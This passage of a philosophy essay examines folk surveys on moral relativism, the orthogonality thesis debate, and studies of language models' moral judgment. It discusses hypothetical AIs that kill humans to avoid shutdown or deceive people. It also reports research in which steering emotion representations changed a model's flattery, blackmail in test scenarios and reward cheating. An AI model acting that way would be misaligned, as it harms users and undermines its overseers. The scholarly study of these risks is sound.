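The share of people who thought that only the critic was correct did not depend significantly on whether the Pentar had feelings, but it did depend on whether the Pentar understood that stabbing hurts. When the Pentar had no feelings but knew that the victim would suffer, 70 percent thought it was mistaken to approve of the stabbing. So most people don't seem to think that a mind has to feel pain before it can be wrong about causing it. However, the Pentar's understanding is only perspective-taking, and the story leaves open whether it could ever see why the pain counts against stabbing anyone.

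People were less likely to call the Pentar mistaken when it knew less, which is odd. A man who thinks a poisonous mushroom is safe because he has never heard of poison is still mistaken, even though his ignorance explains why. Sousa and colleagues say that an ignorant Pentar is in effect judging a harmless act, so it doesn't disagree with the human. But some participants may have been answering a question about blame. One wrote that the Pentar's lack of emotion makes its view correct "in the eyes of her people", which sounds more like an excuse, or a report of what Pentars think, than a claim that stabbing strangers is fine.

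Two further studies used the Mamilons again, but this time the Mamilons committed the acts themselves, in a society that approved of them. In the second study, 254 people read that a critic from outside called an act inherently wrong, regardless of cultural norms. 92 percent agreed with the critic when a father suffocated a healthy child for being unattractive, but only 37 percent agreed when the child was dying in pain of a contagious disease. Similarly, 81 percent agreed when an elder stabbed a young man in the arm to show his power, compared with 43 percent when the stabbing was a rite of passage. Sousa and colleagues conclude that people are objectivists about harm they see as unjust. They make a good case for this about other humans, but they did not run this version with Pentars.

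### What "one of them must be wrong" measures

*The Empirical Case for Folk Indexical Moral Relativism* (Beebe 2021) makes a more basic criticism of this research, including Beebe's own earlier studies. Suppose two Americans disagree about which side of the road people should drive on in the United States. One of them must be wrong, although the rule is only a convention. A relativist would likewise say that if two classmates disagree about murder and their shared culture forbids it, one of them must be wrong. The high scores for Sam therefore show only that people think the two judgments can't both be true, not that anyone believes in objective moral truth.

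The low scores for the Pentar are more informative, since an objectivist ought to say that at least one side is mistaken, however strange the dissenter is. Beebe explains the scores by saying that ordinary people use "wrong" a little like the word "I". If you say "I am a plumber" and I say "I am not a plumber", we can both be right because "I" refers to a different person each time. On his view, "wrong" similarly depends on the moral standards in force where the speaker is. The classmate who calls the stabbing wrong and the Pentar who denies it could then both be right.

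If so, they might not seem to be disagreeing. But Beebe reports that Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe (2018) found people just as likely to say that two judges disagreed when the judges came from different cultures as when they shared one, though less likely to say that one of them had to be wrong. Participants seem to share Horgan and Timmons's intuition that people with different moral codes can disagree, but not the further thought that one side must be mistaken. Khoo and Knobe suggest that two people can disagree by making rival proposals about which norms to adopt.

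Beebe also considers the view that whoever *assesses* a moral judgment should use their own standards, but he thinks the results count against it. Every student in these studies lived in a society that condemns stabbing strangers, so by their own standards the Pentar was wrong and its background shouldn't have mattered.

His theory explains less well why 92 percent of participants agreed that killing an unattractive child is wrong whatever the local norms. Beebe wrote a few months before Sousa and colleagues published that result. He could answer that the participants were still applying their own society's standards when they agreed with the critic. But the critic had said explicitly that the wrongness did not depend on cultural norms, and it is hard to see why people who thought it did would agree.

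Perhaps most people don't have a settled view on whether morality is objective. According to Beebe, the clearest questionnaire is Jennifer Cole Wright's (2018), which asks directly whether an act's wrongness depends on what a person or community thinks of it. She found that 78 percent of participants gave objectivist answers about some moral issues and not others. Matthew Fisher and colleagues (2017) found that people who expected to argue to win were more inclined to say that one side must be wrong than people who expected to argue to learn. Philosophers who appeal to what "we all think" should probably specify the issue and who is disagreeing with whom.

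### Do people expect a cleverer agent to be a better one?

Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, ran nine preregistered studies that asked British adults about intelligence rather than disagreement. They report 3,895 participants in total, but the samples they list add up to 3,913.

In the four pilot studies, people read only about AI. Two of the studies first described a system comparable to current ones, then told participants that a breakthrough had rapidly increased either its intelligence or its morality. Participants told that its intelligence had increased rated the AI as more moral.

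The main studies compared an AI called OmegaAI with a man called Tom. In the first, 695 people read that one of them had tested very high or very low in either intelligence or morality. They rated highly intelligent agents as more moral and more moral agents as more intelligent. The description of intelligence accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in morality ratings. In the second study (739 people), a breakthrough raised the agent's intelligence from very low to superhuman. Tom's morality rating rose by only about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, while OmegaAI's rose by roughly 0.9 points more than his.

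These ratings are hard to interpret because the researchers had defined morality to include both knowing what is right and caring about others. The remaining studies therefore separated the two. *Moral competence* covered knowing people's moral norms, predicting when an act will turn out badly, and explaining why it was right or wrong. *Moral motivation* covered wanting to avoid harm, to help others and to be fair. The researchers also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, which is close to thin rationality.

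People still expected intelligence to bring both competence and the motivation to do good. Among 353 participants, the description of intelligence accounted for about 50 percent of the variation in ratings of competence and 16 percent in ratings of motivation. In a study of 362 people who read about a sudden increase in intelligence, ratings of competence rose by about 2.4 points for both Tom and OmegaAI. Ratings of motivation rose by about half a standard deviation for Tom and a full one for OmegaAI. When the researchers asked another 365 people directly how such an increase would change an agent, most expected it to become more competent and more motivated to do good. The effects were about 1.25 standard deviations for competence and 0.9 for motivation, and were nearly the same for Tom and the AI.

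People expect a clever machine to know the rules and also to care more, which is roughly what someone who accepted both the grasp claim and the motive claim would predict. But the competence questions were mostly about predictive grasp, and none was about evaluative grasp.

The results also don't show that people think intelligence *guarantees* goodness. The stories didn't say what OmegaAI wanted, so participants had to guess, and they could reasonably guess that a very unintelligent agent wouldn't be much good at helping anyone. In the last study, they also expected the more intelligent AI to be more dangerous. Myers and Everett present their findings as a "resistance" to the orthogonality thesis, which says that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. But they acknowledge that the thesis allows intelligence and morality to be correlated in practice, so someone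 could accept it and still give most of these answers.

People may expect different things from different kinds of intelligent agents. Myers and Everett mention a 2022 study by Koverola and colleagues in which people associated superhuman mental ability with immorality in humans who had gained that ability through brain technology. Myers and Everett suggest that researchers could ask about aliens in future studies.

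### Do the two sets of answers conflict?

The American students in 2011 seemed to think that an alien could reason well and approve of murder without being mistaken. In the full description, which Sousa and colleagues reproduce, the Pentars are extraordinarily rational. The British adults seemed to think that intelligence makes an agent more moral. If people believe this, one might expect them to say that a brilliant alien who approves of stabbing strangers is mistaken.

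The difference between the questions probably explains most of this. Sarkissian and colleagues told participants what the Pentars value, while Myers and Everett did not specify OmegaAI's goals. A person can expect most intelligent agents to turn out decent and still accept that Pentars are an exception. The British participants may also have taken "moral" to mean "moral by our standards". A thorough relativist could predict that OmegaAI will pick up human morality and still hold that a Pentar who never does isn't mistaken.

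Participants in neither set of studies were asked whether an alien has a reason to act differently. In the Pentar studies, the alien only gives an opinion about what a human did. Someone might think that this opinion is correct for Pentars, but also that a Pentar holding the knife would have every reason to put it down. A better experiment would give OmegaAI and a Pentar the same strange goal and vary how intelligent they are. Participants would then say, in separate answers, whether each has a reason to stop pursuing the goal, could understand that reason, and would act on it.

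### What philosophers believe

Surveys of philosophers have a similar gap. In 2020, David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed about 1,800 of them for PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work. About 62 percent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 26 percent towards anti-realism. Internalists and externalists about moral motivation were nearly equal in number. Bourget and Chalmers also asked respondents whether they preferred an Aristotelian, a Humean or a Kantian account of practical reason.

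A moral realist can reject the binding claim, so the 62 percent figure does not measure support for it. She might think that cruelty is objectively wrong and also, like Foot, that some agents have no reason to care about morality. A follower of Korsgaard might reject realism because she thinks obligations come from the agent's own reflection, and still hold that every reflective agent has them.

The other two questions don't settle the matter either. The one on moral motivation is about whether people who make moral judgments are moved by them, and a philosopher could answer it without a view on which agents have moral reasons. On the question about practical reason, a philosopher who answers "Kantian" will probably accept the binding claim, but "Humean" and "Aristotelian" are harder to interpret. Smith, for example, defends a Humean theory of motivation but thinks every possible rational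 agent has reasons to help others. An Aristotelian who ties reasons to what is good for a given kind of creature might say that the being at the pump has different reasons from ours.

To find out what philosophers think about the being at the pump, a survey would have to describe the being and ask whether it has a reason to switch the pump off, and then whether it could come to see that reason.

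## Artificial systems: can intelligence and moral understanding come apart?

Suppose the being at the pump is a machine, and its builders keep giving it better sensors, faster planning and more scientific knowledge. If intelligence led to moral understanding, and understanding led to good conduct, the machine would eventually switch the pump off. The people Myers and Everett surveyed would probably expect this. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that it need not happen.

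### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, which is most of thin rationality. His best-known example is an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would turn everything it could reach into paperclips, including people, even if it fully understood that they objected.

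The orthogonality thesis has exceptions. A machine that strongly wanted to be unintelligent wouldn't stay intelligent for long, and Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* also excludes goals so complicated that the agent would need twenty years to check them. The thesis is only about which agents are possible, not which ones people are likely to build.

Armstrong defends a version of the orthogonality thesis by asking what its opponents must believe. If no highly intelligent agent could have a certain goal, then no training could produce one that did. Nor could a rich society build one in a million years, even if a powerful being threatened to destroy everyone unless they succeeded. Armstrong finds this very hard to believe. The threatened engineers wouldn't want the goal for its own sake, so their ability to plan for it doesn't quite show that a mind could have it as a final goal. But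 if they can work out how to keep a pump running however much it harms animals, it is hard to see what would stop them from building a machine that makes the same plans without their misgivings.

Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis could be true even if there are moral facts that every fully rational agent would understand and be moved by. A machine might lack a faculty that full rationality requires and still predict and plan extremely well. He takes no side on whether Parfit's imagined man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays is irrational, because the man could be highly intelligent either way. Even if moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, a machine might never acquire them, or might have other desires strong enough to override them. It might also work so differently from us that it has nothing like beliefs and desires.

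So the orthogonality thesis is compatible with the binding claim, and Parfit could accept both. But it conflicts with the view that thin rationality is enough to make an agent understand moral reasons and act on them.

### Three conditions for a machine that must be moral

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, sets out what would have to be true for every superintelligence, meaning a mind far better than ours at nearly everything, to be moral. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Each condition is close to one of the three claims but differs from it:

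| Häggström's condition | Claim it needs | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| There is an objectively true morality | Binding claim | Moral truths could exist without giving the machine any reason to act |
| Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is | Grasp claim | Being able to learn something doesn't guarantee learning it |
| Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows it will act on it | Motive claim | The motive claim covers only rational agents, and being moved by a reason is less than acting on it |

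The first condition needs the binding claim as well as the motive claim, because the motive claim can help only if the machine has moral reasons that it can understand. Engineers could give a machine an urge to do whatever is right, and it would then behave well whether or not it had any reason to. But its good behavior would come from how they built it, and Häggström is asking what would make *every* superintelligence moral.

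Few philosophers seem to accept the whole combination. Dung reports that in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 65 percent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41 percent towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 percent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

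A machine that had to be moral might still be bad for us. Häggström recalls Bostrom's point that if pleasure were the only good, a moral machine might turn all matter, including human brains, into whatever feels the most pleasure. Bostrom suggested letting it do this everywhere except in the Milky Way.

### Would a general intelligence question its goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to the way people use Bostrom's thesis to argue that AI could wipe out humanity. The argument has two premises:

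1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence like ours, only much greater, and in the second, it means skill at reaching given goals. Humans can ask whether their goals are worth having, and sometimes change them, so a machine with far more general intelligence should be able to do the same.

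Müller and Cannon imagine a hugely improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about AI suppose that it would realise it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. To realise this, it has to think about more than the game. Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't also realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go.

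Häggström replies that the machine *can* consider these moral thoughts, just as it can consider that the moon is made of green cheese. Whether it accepts them depends on whether they are true. For a machine that cares only about Go, he says, "better" means "wins more games", and in that sense it is false that keeping promises is better. But a visitor who tells the machine to keep its promises isn't talking about Go, so Häggström also considers meanings that don't depend on the machine's goal, such as the world's balance of pleasure over suffering. The machine could agree that killing everyone makes this balance worse, and answer that it cares about Go. It would be like a pebble-sorter that has learned what humans mean by "right".

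He also explains why the machine would rarely change its goal after thinking about it. To decide whether another goal would be better, it needs a standard, and its only standard is winning at Go. Adopting another goal would usually mean winning less, so it keeps the one it has. There are odd exceptions: for example, a stronger machine might promise it a vast number of wins if it changed its goal and threaten to ruin every future game if it refused.

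The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever machine couldn't discover a more fundamental standard and switch to it. Häggström answered that the real goal of a machine that did this would have been, from the start, to pursue the simple goal only until it found a worthier one. He later admitted that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a fixed final goal, which his opponents dispute.

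Müller and Cannon seem right that a mind able to think about anything can think about its own goals, though Caligula thought about his and kept them. Müller and Cannon note that people often reconsider a goal because it conflicts with another one. A woman who wants both to finish her novel and to see her children grow up has to ask which matters more, and she may end up wanting different things. A machine with only one goal would have no such conflict. But we don't know that a real superintelligence would have only one, and if it had several, it might need to reflect on them as Müller and Cannon describe.

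Other opponents of the thesis trust general reasoning to reach moral truth. A superintelligence would know that there is no largest prime number, although no instrument can detect this, and they see no reason why it couldn't also discover that agony is worth preventing. Like the realists who answer Street, they add that humans have reasoned beyond the values evolution gave them. Aaronson's claim that the greatest scientists mostly rejected Nazism follows similar reasoning. Even a machine without feelings might try to acquire some out of curiosity, as we might if several alien species told us about a wonderful experience we had never had.

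The comparison with mathematics has some force, since nobody can point to moral facts or to numbers. But a machine that believed in a largest prime could derive a contradiction from that belief, whereas the arguments from agency did not show that ignoring agony is contradictory. Mathematics also helps with almost any goal, so a machine would have a reason to correct its mathematical mistakes. Knowing what humans think about morality would be useful too, especially for deceiving them, but for that the machine would only need to predict their moral judgments. So these opponents need reasoning to include an ability to see that some ends are worth pursuing, in addition to checking for consistency and finding out what works. Humans may have this ability, but Bostrom can say that a machine might lack it and still be extremely intelligent.

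### Dung's two arguments

Leonard Dung defends the orthogonality thesis against two objections. One comes from Müller and Cannon, and from Peter Railton, who suggested that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, engineers could not easily remove a machine's moral abilities without damaging the rest of its intelligence. Dung's reply goes like this:

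1. The orthogonality thesis says that intelligence is independent of final goals. It doesn't say that intelligence is independent of moral reasoning.
2. So a superintelligence might be better than anyone at working out what it ought to do, and might write excellent papers on ethics.
3. Something can motivate it only by contributing to a goal it already has.
4. If it has a single non-moral goal, becoming moral would usually make it less successful at reaching that goal.
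5. So it would usually have no motive to become moral, however well it reasoned about morality.

Dung's argument depends mostly on step 3, which resembles Williams's view of what deliberation can do. A Kantian will reject this step, as Korsgaard rejected a similar assumption of Williams's. The argument therefore shows only that, if motives have to come from earlier motives, skill at moral reasoning isn't enough.

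He also considers the objection that humans regularly revise their final goals. One of his answers is that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. Hunger strikers make this less convincing, because they may still want food but have decided that something else matters more. His other, safer answer is that machines may not revise their final goals even if humans do.

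The second objection is that the motive would come with the knowledge. If there are knowable moral truths, a superintelligence would know them, and if internalism is true, its sincere moral judgments would motivate it. Dung accepts a strong form of internalism for the sake of argument, and replies:

1. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, not a prediction about what a judgment will cause.
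2. Internalists can accept that there could be a professor of ethics who says all the right things and is completely unmoved. They deny only that she is sincerely making moral judgments.
3. In the same way, there could be a machine that says killing is wrong and then kills everyone.
4. Internalism implies that this machine wasn't making a sincere moral judgment. It doesn't imply that the machine is impossible.

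This is a good reply, because calling the machine insincere does not stop it. Those who hope intelligence will produce moral conduct also face a difficulty, since the more closely they tie moral understanding to motivation, the less they can assume that an intelligent machine will have that understanding. If real understanding of agony always moves an agent, then the unmoved machine at the pump has only a predictive grasp of why agony matters. Its critics must then show that enough intelligence would give it an evaluative grasp, which is the grasp claim again.

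Dung finds some support for the thesis in how people build AI. In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns by trial and error to get as much reward as it can, and the programmers decide what earns the reward. Systems have become very skilled at pursuing pointless goals, such as collecting points in video games by going round in circles forever. Dung admits that this may not generalise. Nobody knows whether training for a simple reward could produce a system that can handle a wide range of real tasks, and it is unclear what final goals systems trained in other ways would have.

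### How well do language models judge?

Language models learn to predict text, most of it written by people, and their developers then train them further to give answers that people approve of. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) compared six models with ordinary people on moral problems. Each had to pick out the features that mattered, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion, and say what further information would help. In each of two experiments, nearly 600 members of the public then judged pairs of answers.

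The first experiment used twelve stories from earlier research. No model's answers were significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o's were significantly better on four. The estimates imply that GPT-4o's choice of relevant features would beat the human choice about 58 percent of the time.

The second experiment used twelve new stories, with the morally loaded words removed and the relevant facts hidden among irrelevant ones. Three of the six models did significantly worse than lay people at picking out what mattered, and two of those three also did worse at weighing it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst at picking out the relevant features, where it would be expected to beat a human answer about 41 percent of the time. The models were still about as good as people at giving reasons and reaching conclusions.

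So the earlier stories had probably made the moral issues easier for the models to spot. A story that says a man "betrayed" his friend tells the reader what to notice. If it says instead that he mentioned his friend's illness to their employer, between the weather and the lunch menu, the reader has to see for herself that this matters.

The experiments have limits. The researchers chose the best of several human answers for each story, so those answers weren't typical. The judges may also have responded to style. Professional philosophers took part in the second experiment and did no better than lay people, so either their training didn't help or lay judges didn't reward it. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

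Other researchers have tested whether larger models agree more with people. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) gave 52 models choices like those in the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. Among models with openly available weights, larger ones were closer to human preferences, but updating a model didn't reliably bring it closer. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a smoother pattern, in which the distance from human preferences shrinks as a power of the model's size.

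Language models agree with people more readily about which features of a case matter than about how much they matter. According to MINT's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review of this research, Ahmad and Takemoto found that models tend to exaggerate human preferences. On a measure where 1 means a feature always decides the case, some preferences scored about 0.6 for people and over 0.9 for GPT-4.

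The 2026 study measures agreement with the people in the Moral Machine data, who mostly came from Western countries. It does not measure whether anyone's moral judgments are correct. For most models, nobody outside the company that developed them can check whether the cases were in the training text.

### Judging without being bothered

People often condemn acts that are disgusting but harm nobody, such as eating a pet that has died in an accident, and then struggle to explain why. Psychologists call this *moral dumbfounding*, and many take it as a sign that feelings drive moral judgment. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* tested GPT-4o, o1-Preview and GPT-5 on such cases. The models' judgments were close to people's, though slightly more lenient. For both people and models, the best predictor of how wrong they rated an act was their rating of how much it bothered them, rather than their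 rating of how much harm it did.

In a second experiment, GPT-5 could act on requests as well as judge them. It consistently condemned the taboo acts but often helped when someone asked it to. This looks like amoralism, but GPT-5 may have been leaving the choice to the user, as a librarian might fetch a book she thinks is vile because she thinks the choice is the reader's. It also refused every request that showed malicious intent, so its judgments and conduct sometimes agreed. Its judgments may also have been reports of what most people would say, and nobody would expect such reports to govern its conduct.

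These studies are fairly good evidence that a system can predict moral judgments well without any sympathy that researchers have detected. They also bear on McDowell's doubt that an outsider could learn to apply a word like "cruel". If moral concepts are shapeless, a model without human concerns shouldn't be able to apply them to new cases, unless it has absorbed the effects of those concerns from its training text. That is quite possible, because people who cared about cruelty wrote most of that text.

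### Why good answers do not show evaluative grasp

Human text contains moral explanations as well as verdicts. A model has been trained on thousands of arguments about why one betrayal is worse than another, so its ability to explain a new case is weaker evidence of moral understanding than the same ability would be in an alien. To rule this out, engineers would have to train a capable system on text with no moral argument, and also leave out the novels, court reports and medical notes that show what upsets people. If that system still concluded that agony is a reason not to run a pump, followers of Hume would find that hard to explain.

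Some results suggest that models' moral verdicts can be poorly connected to their reasons. MINT describes work by Nunes and colleagues on GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both now old. The general values these models endorsed explained 1 to 10 percent of the variation in their judgments of particular cases, compared with 17 to 38 percent for people.

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added an emotion to descriptions of everyday acts, so that someone buying a puppy from a breeder did it "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". Most of the seven models they tested judged an act more acceptable when the emotion was positive and less acceptable when it was negative. The largest shifts, in a small model, were about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. Human judges showed no consistent pattern of this kind. An emotion can be relevant, since pride in hurting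 someone is worse than regret, but joy is hardly a reason for buying a puppy from a breeder. The smaller models seem to have responded partly to the tone of the words. More capable models shifted much less, which could mean that they weigh the considerations better or that they predict people's judgments better.

Language models are not a clear example of minds without emotion either. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) describes how Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found representations of emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. Related emotions had similar representations, and the same representations appeared in many contexts. Strengthening or weakening them changed how often the model flattered users, used blackmail in test scenarios, or cheated on a task to earn rewards.

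Zare points out that a representation can influence behaviour without the system feeling anything, as a novelist's idea of grief can affect what she writes while she is cheerful. But if a model turned out to understand why suffering matters, a follower of Hume could say that these representations played the role of sympathy, and we don't know enough about them to rule that out. Researchers could suppress a model's representation of compassion and see whether it still noticed the buried facts in Kilov's stories. But if it stopped noticing them, that might show only that judging cruelty requires the *concept* of compassion.

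*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current models lack moral competence if that requires motivation and concern for others. This is a reasonable way to use the term, but it does not help settle the question, because under that definition no machine could show that an agent without concern for others can understand moral reasons.

Training a model to give approved answers also makes those answers harder to take as evidence of moral understanding. Blair's patients raised a similar problem, since they may have upheld every rule to impress the staff. A patient might drop the act in private, but training has built approval into how the model answers, and it may have no other opinion to reveal. Asking it whether it really sees why agony matters doesn't solve the problem, because the same training affects its answers about itself.
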